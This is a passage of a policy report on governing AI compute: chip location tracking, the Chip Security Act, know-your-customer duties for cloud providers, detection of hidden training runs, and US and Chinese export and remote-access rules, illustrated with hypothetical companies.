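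On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips, to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia said that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs and would let customers verify the location of their chips for BIS audits. Even if each of those GPUs were as powerful as three H100s, together they would make up less than 2% of the world's AI compute. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that cloud companies in the region must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official Nvidia partners.

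The announcement gave no start date and no penalty for refusing. According to Voltgrid News, the signed identity check works only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, so it would not cover Larkfield's H100s. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, since a missing chip may implicate a good customer. CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers to avoid such conflicts of interest.

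### Buildings, power and inspections

Large data centres are difficult to hide. They need planning permits, a high-capacity power connection and rows of cooling equipment that show up in satellite images. Epoch AI uses all of these in its public database of the largest sites, and estimates a site's electrical power partly from its visible cooling units. Electrical power gives only a ceiling on the number of chips. The real number could be much lower if some halls are empty, and the site's computing capacity depends on which chips are inside.

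Outside researchers have found the biggest sites but only part of the total. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which compiled data on 500 clusters from public sources, estimated that these held 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in early 2025. Governments can find more because they can demand connection records from grid operators and read permits that companies keep out of public view. These records would still make large sites easier to find than small ones. Larkfield's 4,000 chips need only about 8 megawatts, an ordinary load for a factory, and a photograph of the roof can't show the chips' serial numbers, their owner's name or whether they were imported legally.

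Confirming where the chips are requires someone to go inside the data centre. Avellar and Grunewald describe an inspection in which the company first hands over its export licence, a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks, and the inspector then checks a random sample of chips against the list. This requires a reliable list, so inspections and registers depend on each other.

Smugglers can also stage what inspectors see. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme put dummy servers with copied labels and serial-number stickers in place of machines that had already left, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to confirm the identity of everyone they meet and to test that the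 equipment runs.

Video inspections cost less, but a company might feed the inspector AI-generated footage. The inspector can make this harder by giving staff unpredictable instructions, such as opening a particular rack or holding up a code. Both video and in-person inspections mainly confirm what a company has already declared. In Iraq in the 1980s, international nuclear inspectors relied heavily on checks of declared facilities and failed to detect a secret weapons programme.

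CSET compared all these options and preferred a central system of delay checks, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. That division of labour seems right, because checking thousands of chips by signal costs almost nothing extra. BIS has too few staff to visit every site, but it could send someone to the handful where chips have stopped responding.

### The Chip Security Act

The main attempt to make this compulsory is the Chip Security Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the US Congress in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version unanimously in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable verification of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden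 destination.

The bill does not prescribe a technology. Delay checks and periodic on-site audits would both qualify, and the audits would let data centres with no outside connection comply. Commerce would also have to write a rule requiring reports to BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted or there was evidence of tampering.

The original bill allowed 180 days for the main requirement. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert who wants faster action, objects to the longer deadline. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because a company that can predict an inspection can move chips beforehand. Commerce would have up to two years to assess stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, so if the bill became law in December 2026, these mechanisms might not arrive until the end of 2030. Epoch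 AI gives a median of 3.9 years for a leading chip's useful life at the frontier, so most of today's chips would be past that point by then.

The committee's text is also weak on existing chips, because it applies when someone exports, re-exports or transfers them. If the 4,000 chips in country B were already there when the rule began, Larkfield would apparently have no duty until it moved or sold them. The text also allows, but doesn't require, Commerce to record the location and end user of every exported chip, which would be close to a national register.

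Industry opposition centred on whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could track the chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. But a few weeks later Nvidia decided to require its own tracking tool, which makes the claim of infeasibility hard to sustain, at least for new chips.

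The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, gave it on 3 December. By 9 December the House's final version of the defence bill contained the Act, along with two bills restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that Congress was expected to pass the defence bill within days.

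### Objections to tracking

Some opponents fear that any tracking feature would weaken the chip's security. In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator questioned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025), the regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors (hidden means of access) or kill switches, and argued against adding any.

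Supporters of the bill reply that location checks need neither, because the chip only has to sign a short message with a key it already has. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group Center for AI Safety Action Fund, quotes a clause saying that the bill must not be read as requiring a kill switch or any other mechanism that could hinder the chip's operation. That is a good answer on the present bill but less reassuring about the future, because Foster plans to introduce another bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. A foreign buyer could reasonably see that as a kill switch controlled by the US government.

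Delay checks intrude little on privacy because they reveal only a chip's rough distance from known landmarks and nothing about the data on it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version that discloses even less, in which a secure chip measures its own distance from the landmarks and reports only that it is in a permitted area. That would be enough for a customs officer looking for smuggled chips, but not for a tax office, which would need to know which country the chip is in.

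Distrust among foreign buyers could do more harm, since a tracking rule that drove them to Huawei would leave the United States with fewer chips to track. Transformer reports this concern but notes that Huawei remains far behind in quality and scale. Beijing denounced the plan to add the three bills to the defence act as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

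Buyers who depend on American chips may accept tracking if it gets them a licence sooner. Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that Richard Rudometkin, an executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained of "an entirely new layer of compliance" for honest customers there, but said the company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval. This is one seller's view, and governments buying chips for their own use may not share it.

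Another objection is that a chip's location matters less than its use. Larkfield's chips would send a landmark in country B the same replies whether Larkfield or Osier was using them.

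## Requiring cloud providers to identify and report their customers

Larkfield knows that Osier is using its chips, because it gave Osier an account and sends it a bill. Any cloud provider similarly knows who pays it, how many chips they use and for how long, and it can cut them off. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, named after the checks that banks make on their clients, would require providers to identify their customers and report them to the government.

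Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, add that a government keeps more control over chips that are rented out than over chips that are exported, because a provider can end a rental at any time, while an exporter can't take a chip back.

### From the identity check to the cut-off

Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would have to identify any customer whose compute use approached a set limit. It would collect the customer's proof of incorporation, tax number and list of directors, and the birth dates, home addresses and identity numbers of its ultimate owners. Egan and Heim use the US Treasury's definition of an owner, which is anyone who holds at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. The provider would check these details against government registers and ask what the compute was for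 and whether the customer would sublet any of it.

The provider would then count chip-hours (one chip rented for one hour), which it already does for billing. At 40% of its 16-bit peak, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. A limit of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore about 7 million chip-hours, which would cost $14 million at Larkfield's price of $2 per chip-hour. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of the limit. Osier, which uses 96,000 chip-hours a day, would reach those levels on days 37 and 59 and the limit on day 73. If the identity check was still incomplete by then, Larkfield would have to end the service. In practice, Larkfield would probably have done the check at the start, since customers this large usually negotiate a contract with the sales staff.

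Customers could legally cross the limit, but the provider would keep a record of those that did. It would report a customer to the government only if the customer matched a "high-risk" profile, for example because it was on a US export blacklist or could not explain where its money came from. The government could then order the provider to stop serving that customer.

The count also overstates the size of any one training run. Egan and Heim note that a developer's total compute use, including experiments, can be two to four times that of the run itself. This matters little if the limit only triggers an identity check, but a chip-hour total alone would be poor evidence that someone had failed to report a run.

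*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, proposes that providers verify what customers say about their computing use as well as who they are. If a customer said it was training several small models, the provider would check whether its usage pattern matched. Before supplying enough chips for a very large training run, the provider could also require proof that the developer had notified the government. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes stricter rules, under which providers would log all use and refuse unverified customers any compute above a set limit.

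### The American rule of January 2024

The US Commerce Department proposed a rule on 29 January 2024 that was broader than either scheme in some ways and narrower in others. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however small, and report those who used the service to train large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* points out that this could have covered every sufficiently large model, because the proposal left the technical definition to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could also have granted exemptions and restricted customers from particular countries, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

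If Larkfield were American, the rule would have required it to identify Osier. But the rule apparently would not have covered its subsidiary in country D, which is a foreign company with its own chips and so neither a US provider nor a reseller of a US service. The rule also excluded American customers, partly because it relied on a law that gives the president emergency powers over dealings with foreigners. *Governing Through the Cloud* concludes that covering domestic customers would probably require new legislation.

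The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group, asked the Commerce Department to let providers rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models (i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024)). That would have been cheaper, but the government would have learned little more than it could by asking developers directly.

Commerce had not adopted the rule as of the March 2025 copy in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The identity checks came from an order that President Trump signed in 2021 to combat hacking through rented servers, and the AI reports came from Executive Order 14110, which he revoked in January 2025. BIS then turned to export licensing. Since 19 November 2026, it has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to companies with an ultimate parent in China or certain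 other countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Providers therefore have to find out who ultimately owns their customers to know whether they need a licence.

The European Union already requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report figures such as installed power, energy use and the volume of data going in and out. Larkfield's cluster is well above that size, so Larkfield would have to report these figures if country B were in the EU, but they would not identify Osier. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?* finds that international rules for compute providers would have strong benefits.

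### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* drew on providers' privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers to establish what information they can observe. They already collect much of this information for billing and maintenance.

| Information | What it shows | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Often |
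| Chips ordered and hours used | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | How hard the chips are working, and signs of the type of work | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | A closer estimate of the type and amount of work | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code, data and model | What the customer is actually doing | Providers normally cannot look |

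A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate. The chips exchange a lot of data with one another but little with the outside internet, whereas a service for the public has to keep receiving questions and sending answers. Numerical precision is less useful for telling training from inference, because training doesn't necessarily use more bits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that developers have trained large models at 8 bits.

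### Telling training from inference

Researchers have trained software to use this kind of data to classify computing workloads. One test cited in *Governing Through the Cloud* reached 95% accuracy on AI workloads from ten model designs. According to the paper, such results probably would not carry over to a commercial cloud, because the researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves on a few types of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if every mistake led to a report to a regulator.

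Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be told apart from other work. They took nine readings a second from each chip, including its power draw, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It missed 1.1% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work. Training is hard to conceal because the chips must also work out how to adjust the weights, which brings the total computation to about three times that of inference on the same amount of text.

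The researchers then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the classifier in response. In the hardest round, where the evader could study the classifier's inner workings, the classifier caught between 43% and 87% of disguises that were new to it. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training spread over several GPUs. This case matters more because nobody trains a leading model on one chip, although the largest machines in the experiment had only eight.

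Even a small error rate produces many false alarms when few customers are hiding anything. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large customers, ten of them are secretly training models, and it tests each customer once. At Rahman and Tajdari's error rates, it would flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 30 innocent customers, so about three out of four alerts would be wrong. Such alerts would be acceptable grounds for asking a customer for an explanation, but a poor basis for cutting off service automatically.

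### Companies that use their own chips

Google trains its models on its own chips, so it would be reporting on itself. Close business partners may also be reluctant to report one another. *Governing Through the Cloud* gives the examples of Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and suggests whistleblower schemes and direct inspections.

Rahman and Tajdari's method is also weaker when a company runs its own chips. A cloud provider controls the machines its customers rent and can protect the readings, but a company could forge readings from its own chips unless the hardware prevented it. A regulator would therefore need a measurement that the company didn't control.

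In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. From 930 five-second recordings, they could tell training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy. Their attempts to disguise training slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested only one chip, and fitting a sensor to each of Larkfield's 4,000 would be a major job.

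A single meter for the whole building would be easier to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) identified training by its rhythm, as chips alternate about once a second between heavy calculation and a pause to exchange results. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training, with a false-alarm rate of 1% for each five-minute observation. A day has 288 observations, so a site doing no training would set off about three false alarms a day if the regulator treated each observation separately.

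Combining a day's observations works better than judging each five-minute period separately. Although the most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of those periods, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training tests, the disguise required 93% to 267% more compute for the same result. But all the power data came from simulations, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could cause false alarms. The method needs a trial at a real data centre before a regulator could rely on it.

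### Shell companies and divided orders

When the United States made banks report transactions above $10,000, people began to split their payments to stay below that figure, a practice known as structuring. Osier could split its compute in the same way. To repeat Larkfield's run of 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, it could rent 2,000 chips from each of two providers. Each provider would count 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below a limit of 10²⁵.

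*Governing Through the Cloud* argues that structuring would be impractical for the next generation of models. Each generation typically needs about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the limit were set just above what today's models use, a developer would have to find more than ten large providers. This argument is persuasive for a run far above the limit, but not for one like Osier's, which is only 20% over.

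A customer could also do part of a run with one provider and then move to another, so the paper advises providers to record the speed of the computation as well as the total. If Osier left after 30 days, its total would be below the limit, but the provider could tell from the speed of its 4,000 chips that it could reach the limit in 73 days.

Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are optimistic about catching customers who split their training across providers to avoid being reported. Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines. Providers would also have to compare customer lists, which competition law may restrict. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing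 the rest.

This would fail if Osier used a different shell company for each order, unless the providers traced both companies to the same owner. Five shareholders with 20% each would all fall below the 25% threshold, and the provider would have to find out which of them, if any, controlled the company.

Customer checks at banks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022. A compute scheme limited to the largest customers should cost far less because it would involve few providers and customers. The Commerce Department's proposal to identify every foreign customer was closer to the banking model.

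Banks also largely neglected their reporting duties from 1972 until 1985, when the government's $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports. Cloud providers have a similar reason to be lenient, because a customer they turn away may be worth tens of millions of dollars a year.

### Confidentiality and conflicting laws

AI developers treat their code and data as trade secrets, and cloud providers promise not to look at them. Some providers offer confidential computing, which uses chip features to hide a customer's work even from the provider. The same technology might eventually let a developer prove one fact to regulators, such as the amount of compute used in a run, without revealing anything else. *Governing Through the Cloud* cautions that nobody has fully validated this in commercial use.

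The EU's data protection rules mainly protect individuals, so they are less of an obstacle to reporting a company's chip-hours than to reporting its owners' birth dates and home addresses, which are personal data. The European Court of Justice has struck down two successive agreements on sending personal data to the United States because they did not adequately protect Europeans' privacy. Larkfield could face an order from country A to report Osier's owners and a law in country C that forbids it.

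To avoid this, Larkfield could report to Osier's own government, which would pass on agreed information to country A, much as governments already exchange data on bank accounts. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes this for close allies. It would be harder between rivals, who might suspect each other of using the reports to spy.

Osier could also avoid Larkfield's questions by renting from a provider in a country that doesn't require them. Country A would then lose the customer and the information.

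## Licensing exports of chips and remote access to them

The United States can put pressure on foreign compute providers that don't vet their customers by controlling their supply of chips. Almost all advanced chips depend on American designs, software or factory equipment, so the United States can withhold them from a provider or attach conditions to their supply. It does this through export licences, and since November 2026 whether a provider needs a licence can depend on which customers it serves.

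### What a licence covers

An American exporter applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a licence under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods with both civilian and military uses. The application names the chips, their combined total processing performance (TPP), the companies involved and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, then approves the sale, refuses it or attaches conditions. The decision depends largely on the review policy for the destination. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a strong reason not to, while under case-by-case review they start with no presumption either way.

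A chip sale may need a licence because of the destination, the recipient or the intended use. A shipment of H100s to Beijing needs one because of the destination. If a Chinese company orders the same chips for its Paris office, the exporter needs a licence because of the recipient.

US law also applies to the chips after delivery. Moving them from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and giving them a new user or a new use within the same foreign country is an in-country transfer. Either can require a US licence even if nobody involved is American. Larkfield would be re-exporting its chips if it trucked them from country B to a neighbouring country, and making an in-country transfer if it sold them to another company in B.

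Many AI chips never enter the United States, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan and other firms build them into servers in Asia. The foreign direct product rule brings these chips under US law. It covers foreign-made items that are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or that come from a factory relying on major equipment that is itself such a product. Since the leading chip factories all use American equipment, the rule covers practically every advanced chip made outside China.

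### From the first controls to the May 2026 guidance

BIS introduced the controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. They applied to chips that were fast and could also exchange data with other chips at high speed, so Nvidia designed versions for China with slower connections. In October 2023 BIS removed the connection speed criterion and extended the licence requirement to many more countries, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, to stop chips from reaching China through them.

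The 2023 rule also covered Chinese companies outside China. Since 17 November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the list of countries under a US arms embargo. That list includes China, Russia and Iran.

The Biden administration's last step was far broader. *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a licence for advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. It exempted most sales to 18 close partners. Most other countries would each have been limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s, although companies with special approval could have exceeded the limit. The rule also controlled the weights of some advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis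 & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement left it unclear whether the older rule on Chinese companies abroad still applied. The AI Diffusion Rule had moved the licence requirement for the most powerful chips into a different section of the regulations, as part of a worldwide requirement that BIS had now stopped enforcing. Exporters asked whether they still needed a licence to sell to, for example, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia. A year later, on 31 May 2026, BIS answered in *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that they still needed one.

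The licence requirement carries strict liability, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, so an exporter that sells to a Chinese-owned company without a licence breaks the law even if it didn't know who owned the company. BIS added that "bona fide operators" of data centres could keep using chips they already had "until further notice". But the guidance does not define the term (Holland & Knight, 2026), so operators could not be sure they qualified.

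Meanwhile, BIS had made it easier to sell chips to China itself. Since January 2026, under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it has reviewed some exports to China case by case instead of presuming it will deny them. The policy covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders and that total shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of total shipments to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips before they are exported. The buyer must screen its own customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran.

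These terms apply only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for re-exports from other countries and for Chinese companies abroad. A Chinese company could therefore have a better chance of getting H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. One reason may be that chips leaving the United States have to pass through an American laboratory, and the government can collect a 25% charge on them. But the difference is hard to explain on security grounds alone, because the company would have the same chips in either city.

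### The rule of November 2026

By then, Chinese companies that could not easily buy the chips were renting them abroad. BIS responded with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with public comments open until 19 January 2027. The rule calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence" because a recent executive order changed the official term.

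The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips when the sender knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies a "significant" amount of computing power to a company from Macau or a D:5 country. The rule covers any company that is headquartered in one of those places or whose ultimate parent is, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore. BIS reviews licence applications case by case.

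"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、先端AIチップの「遠隔利用」を輸出規制に* (2026), a Japanese news report on the full text, puts this at about 760 H100s, or 2,500 chips with a TPP of 4,800, one of the cut-offs for the main control list. Compute from "linked data centres" also counts. These sites share resources, balance workloads and copy data between them as a single system, so a provider can't stay below the threshold by spreading one customer's work over connected buildings.

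The rule also covers indirect supply. If a Singaporean company rents the chips and uses them to train a model for a Chinese company, or provides a model to one, the computing power counts as "for" the Chinese company, provided the data centre knows about it.

In US export law, knowledge includes being aware that something is highly probable. An exporter therefore can't protect itself by ignoring obvious signs. It has a defence if a customer deceived it convincingly, but it would not have that defence if it had sold the chips to the same company. BIS expects data centres and exporters to check their customers thoroughly and find out whether anyone from the listed countries has a stake in them or controls them, even through other companies. A provider should look for minority Chinese shareholders, although the licence requirement applies only if the customer's headquarters or ultimate parent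 is in one of those countries.

The requirement can also arise long after the original sale. If a data centre starts supplying a Chinese customer above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change of use, even if it had no part in the export. Morrison Foerster add that operators can't rely on the usual US *de minimis* exemption for foreign-made products that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, so a Malaysian company that builds H100s into its own servers is still covered.

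Data centres that were already supplying such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a serious threat to an operator that expects to replace its chips every few years, but much less so to one that plans to run its existing chips until they wear out.

An exception covers commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show each user, because BIS does not consider them the same security threat. According to the Japanese report, the system may only rank, filter and recommend goods or content based on users' behaviour, and the exception comes with a duty to report. A recommender system that also generates text, images or software does not qualify. Providers would therefore have to know what their customers run, which they normally cannot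 see directly.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS considers these countries to have a "higher-than-normal" risk of chips being diverted to forbidden buyers. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

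Companies with a US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in the five countries without a licence, but the exporter must report the transactions. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026) in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. They list the names and addresses of everyone involved and of their ultimate parents, the destination, the product and its TPP. This would give the government a useful record of who received which chips, but it would cover only these companies in five countries and would not show where the chips went afterwards.

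BIS expects the rule to generate about 970 additional reports a year, taking 440 hours and costing $16,720 in total. At about 27 minutes per report, this estimate can hardly include the cost of finding out who owns every large cloud customer.

### How far renting now counts as exporting

Before this rule, BIS had long held that cloud computing, the supply of computing capacity over a network, was not subject to the export regulations. It took this position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The customer sends data and gets back results, but receives no chip, controlled software or controlled technology. A Malaysian data centre could therefore rent H100s to a Chinese company that could not have bought them without a licence.

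Wiley Rein concludes that the new rule "materially narrows" this position without overturning it. BIS still doesn't treat an hour of computing time as an export. Instead, it requires a licence for the chips, which do cross borders, depending on whom the data centre serves. This fits BIS's authority under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to regulate exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of items. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would give BIS direct authority over remote access.

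The rule doesn't require a licence for smaller rentals or for customers without a headquarters or parent in the listed countries. It also appears not to cover data centres inside the United States, because their chips aren't exported or re-exported, and an "in-country transfer" means one within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made American cloud providers identify their foreign customers, but it never took effect. A Chinese company could therefore face fewer checks when renting chips in Virginia than in Malaysia, unless another restriction, such as a blacklist, applied to it.

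BIS also claims that some rentals were already illegal, arguing that the existing controls cover a data centre if a Chinese company has remote use of more than 50% of its computing power. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims in the rule about past deployments "significant but contestable". An operator that relied on the 2009 opinion would have had little reason to think that its customer's share of the computing power mattered, so penalising the operator now would be hard to justify.

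### A Malaysian data centre with 2,000 H100s

Kelana, a hypothetical Malaysian-owned company, has a data centre in Johor. It bought 2,000 H100s in 2025, when BIS was not enforcing a general licence requirement for Malaysia. At about 15,800 TPP each, the chips total 31.6 million TPP. One of Kelana's customers is Lanting, a hypothetical AI developer headquartered in Shanghai. The table shows how the November rule would apply to different arrangements, assuming Kelana has no other customers from the listed countries.

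| Kelana's arrangement | TPP supplied | Licence for remote access? |
|---|---|---|
| 500 H100s rented to Lanting | 7.9 million | No |
| 800 H100s rented to Lanting | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 400 in Johor and 400 at a linked site in Thailand | 12.6 million | Yes |
| 400 in Johor and 400 at an unconnected site | 6.3 million at each | Probably not |
| 800 rented to a Singaporean company that trains a model for Lanting | 12.6 million | Yes, if Kelana knows |
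| 800 rented to Lanting only to rank products in an online shop | 12.6 million | No, but with a duty to report |
| 1,100 rented to Lanting | 17.4 million | Yes, and BIS says older controls already applied |

Suppose Lanting has been renting 800 chips from Kelana since June 2026, for about $14 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. Kelana has until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. It could instead reduce the rental to 750 chips, or 11.9 million TPP, which is below the threshold, and lose less than $0.9 million a year. Many providers will probably do this, so BIS would not learn about their customers from licence applications.

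Suppose Kelana wants to buy another 1,000 chips. The exporter needs a licence because Malaysia is one of the five added countries, even if Kelana has stopped serving Lanting. BIS can ask about all of Kelana's customers before deciding. If Kelana had an American parent company, the exporter would only have to report the sale. But Kelana would still need a licence to supply Lanting with 800 chips, because the exemption for US-owned companies covers only the requirement for the five countries.

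BIS officers cannot enter the building in Johor without Malaysia's agreement. BIS's power over Kelana comes mostly from its ability to block Kelana's next order of chips or add the company to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist that would also cut it off from other American technology. The rule also puts pressure on Malaysia, because BIS will monitor which countries tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, stricter licensing or a lower status under US export law.

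### China's draft controls

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use the model through a website, an app or a programming interface.

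Suppose that Lanting has made a restricted model and wants to sell it to a bank in Brazil. The draft would require a licence if Lanting installed the model on the bank's own servers, but not if the bank sent its questions over the internet to Lanting's servers in Shanghai. Each government is restricting what foreigners most want from its companies. China would control the transfer of the model but not its remote use, while the United States has just extended its controls to remote use of hardware and formally withdrawn its control on weights.

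The draft exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. China may therefore have a record of these transfers before it decides which to refuse.

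### Arguments for and against

The best argument for controlling remote access is that refusing to sell a company a chip achieves little if it can rent the same chip in another country. BIS says that this computing power could train and run models for designing weapons, spying and disrupting networks. There is also some evidence that the rentals matter. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips.

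The November rule's 12-million threshold measures the combined speed of the chips a customer rents but not how long it rents them. Apparently, Lanting could rent 750 H100s all year without a licence (6.6 million chip-hours), but renting 800 for a week would require one (134,000 chip-hours). It could also rent 750 chips from each of several unconnected providers without a licence. A threshold based on chip-hours would measure the work more accurately, but the exporter has to know whether it needs a licence before the work is done.

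Stopping the rentals could also weaken US control over Chinese companies' use of chips. Renting is easier to control than selling, as Egan and Heim argue, and the United States loses that control if a Chinese company stops renting from a Malaysian data centre and turns to smuggled chips or Huawei's. This argument would be stronger if Huawei could supply enough chips to replace the rentals, but it made only about 6% of the world's chips in 2025. For now, cutting off access would probably slow some Chinese developers down.

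The November rule is harder to reconcile with the January policy. If the danger is that a Chinese developer will train a powerful model, approving a sale of H200s to a data centre in China seems riskier than letting the same company rent them in Malaysia, where someone else can switch them off. BIS could answer that it reviews both case by case and can refuse either. But then decisions depend on officials' discretion, and companies have no clear public standard for predicting them.

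The choice of countries has also drawn criticism. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) objects that BIS published no country-by-country evidence of diversion and set no way to measure whether the new requirements work. Better enforcement of the old rules might have achieved as much. The objections are fair, especially since a company in Malaysia now needs a licence that an otherwise identical company in Portugal does not.

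A related concern is that BIS will have to process applications and investigate violations under a rule that others wrote. BIS said in its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, told Stan that, to the fellow's knowledge, this had never happened before with a BIS rule.

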